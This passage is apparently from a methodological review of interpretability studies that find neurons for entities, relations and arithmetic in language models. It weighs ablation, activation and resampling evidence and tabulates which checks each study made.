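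With just two prompts per entity, $s_z$ is very unreliable. A neuron with $z$ values of 5.00 and 5.02 scores more than five times as high as one with 20 and 22, although the close agreement could easily be luck. The score may also favour early layers, which would help explain why nearly all the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first six layers. Attention has had little chance to carry information about the attribute to the name in those layers, so activations probably vary less between prompts.

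The score compares an entity with general prompts, not with other entities, so a neuron that responds to names in general could score well. But nearly every entity had its own top neuron. The exceptions include Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the neurons at that word, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than to the entity. However, Mexico and New Mexico had different top neurons, so the last word alone doesn't determine the top neuron.

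Tests with other spellings also suggest that the neurons respond to more than one string of characters. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. After instruction tuning, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers multiplied their activations by negative numbers, which is more drastic than setting them to zero. At a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a filter that combined this test with checks that the neuron was in an early layer and that the model still worked.

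The other 69 entities each had a candidate neuron, but it did not pass. They include Elizabeth II, George Washington, China, Italy and *The Matrix*. People had the lowest pass rate, with 26 of 48 passing, compared with 105 of the other 152 entities. All 16 candidates in the first layer failed.

Some of these entities may depend on several interchangeable neurons. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". When only these six and a few generally active neurons were left on in their layers, removing all six changed the predictions greatly, but removing any one barely changed them, so testing neurons one at a time would have ruled out all six.

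The researchers also tried the reverse of ablation. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal state of all the entities, and then activated the neuron for the entity they had removed. The correct answer was among the model's five likeliest next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the questions that it could answer with the real name. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, the figure was 1.8 per cent. They used whichever activation strength worked best for each entity, so 63.3 per cent is probably too high, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

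The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen family. In each of four other models, only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the ablation filter. Activating the top neurons then worked for 23 of 37 entities in OLMo-7B, but for only 5 of 40 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Neurons for relations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "chief executive of", regardless of which company the prompt names. They used 12 relations and two Llama-2 models, with prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

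For each relation, the researchers used prompts that the model answered correctly as targets and four times as many prompts about other relations as controls. They averaged each neuron's output over all tokens and scored the neuron by average precision, which would be about 0.2 by chance with this ratio of targets to controls. They counted each column of the MLP weight matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model, and selected the top 3,000.

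They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy reached zero for only one relation, the country of a landmark, and only in the larger model.

The new facts had different subjects, so the neurons can't be specific to the companies or people in the original prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons must be specific to the relation. But the old and new prompts also had the same kind of subject. Every prompt about a chief executive names a company, while most of the controls don't, so a neuron for company names would rank highly, and removing it could lower accuracy on new companies too.

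The researchers partly tested this by selecting neurons for kinds of subject, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a". Some of these were also relation neurons, especially for companies and their chief executives, but most neurons belonged to only one group. The neurons also don't seem tied to the English wording, since switching them off usually lowered accuracy in five other languages.

The relations for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in the smaller model, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Many of the same people also appeared in both relations, so a researcher could run a crossed test by asking for the mother and the father of each person and scoring the difference.

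Switching off neurons for one relation often affected others. Removing the neurons for which sport a person plays lowered accuracy on the position they play, but removing the position neurons did not lower accuracy on the sport. Some removals improved accuracy on other relations. In the smaller model, removing neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations raised accuracy on mothers. With 50 facts per relation, however, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, so small improvements may be due to chance.

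The damage also depended on how many neurons the researchers switched off. Switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent for the constellation of a star, while accuracy for a person's occupation was still about 20 per cent with 50,000 off. Across all 12 relations, 103 answers were correct with the top 1,000 neurons off but wrong with the top 3,000 off. Switching off only the additional 2,000 changed 25 of those answers, so most of the failures required switching off both groups.

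### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Naganna and colleagues review earlier studies that found small sets of arithmetic neurons, mostly in middle and later layers. Removing these neurons badly damages arithmetic but largely spares other abilities. Studies differ in the scores they use to find such neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses the Fisher score, which divides the variance between categories by the variance within them. For two equally large categories, this gives the same ranking as the absolute value of Cohen's d. The selected neurons formed separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum or difference.

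In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) started from the model's answer rather than the neurons' activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?", pairing every month, weekday or hour with every offset.

They first searched the residual stream for a causal subspace, a small set of directions that carries the answer. They copied only the part of the residual stream along those directions from one prompt into another, and adjusted the directions until the model gave the first prompt's answer. In layer 18, the subspace for months carried an ordinary sum. When they copied that part from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum (14 for six months after August), or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month.

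They then scored each MLP neuron in layer 18 by how much of its output lies in the subspace:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector, and $R$ keeps only the part along the chosen directions. The score is 1 if the whole output lies in the subspace spanned by those directions and 0 if none of it does. For addition, the subspace had 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random output would score about 0.06. Twenty-eight neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer, scored above 0.4. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28 for addition.

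This score doesn't depend on how active a neuron is, so a neuron that never activates could score 1. Ablation therefore matters more here than for most scores. These are the accuracies in per cent, for offsets within one cycle:

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
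| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |

Removing 28 neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the other 14,308 in the layer. With new wordings, removing the 28 still lowered accuracy, but not always by more than removing the others did. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 23.0 per cent without the 28 neurons and to 20.3 per cent without the others.

The activations of these neurons rise and fall as the sum grows, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Many swing between positive and negative values, so their average activation over all sums could be close to zero. A mean difference between addition and entity prompts might therefore miss them, as it misses neuron D.

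Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the errors the model made with only the 28 neurons left on involved large numbers. They also didn't test subtraction or questions such as "four months before July". The neurons clearly help the model add, but nobody has shown that they are specific to addition.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether attribution, which takes much less compute, would find the same neurons. They used 256 prompts per task and ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their mean absolute activation times gradient. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays, or 60.7 to 93.3 per cent. Forty neurons chosen at random would include fewer than one of these on average.

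The agreement is impressive for two very different scores, but the test was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which layer to examine. At least 20 neurons in each top 40 weren't in the earlier selection. Some may be the missing long-period neurons. The ranking had no control category, so others may matter for any prediction, as neuron E does.

### Which checks the studies made

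| Study | Cut | Resampling | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* | Top 1, compared with the top 5 only when activating neurons | No repeat with new attributes | Yes, with other entities as controls but no random neurons |
| Liu and colleagues | Top 3,000, with other sizes from 10 to 50,000 | New controls only, with "little change" but no overlap figure | Yes, with new facts, other relations and random neurons not matched by layer |
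| Feucht and colleagues | Threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye, with no alternatives | No repeat within a task, but similar scores across four tasks | Yes, with new wordings and the rest of the layer, but no unrelated task |
| Shilov and colleagues, arithmetic test | Top 40 only | No repeat with new prompts | Not for the top 40 |

The four studies in the table are weakest on resampling, although it would often take little work. The entity study had a list of 100 attributes and used two prompts per entity. Dividing the list into 50 separate pairs and repeating the selection with each would show how often the same neuron ranks first. For relations, the researchers could select neurons separately on each half of the target facts. Splitting by wording would be a harder test for all four studies.
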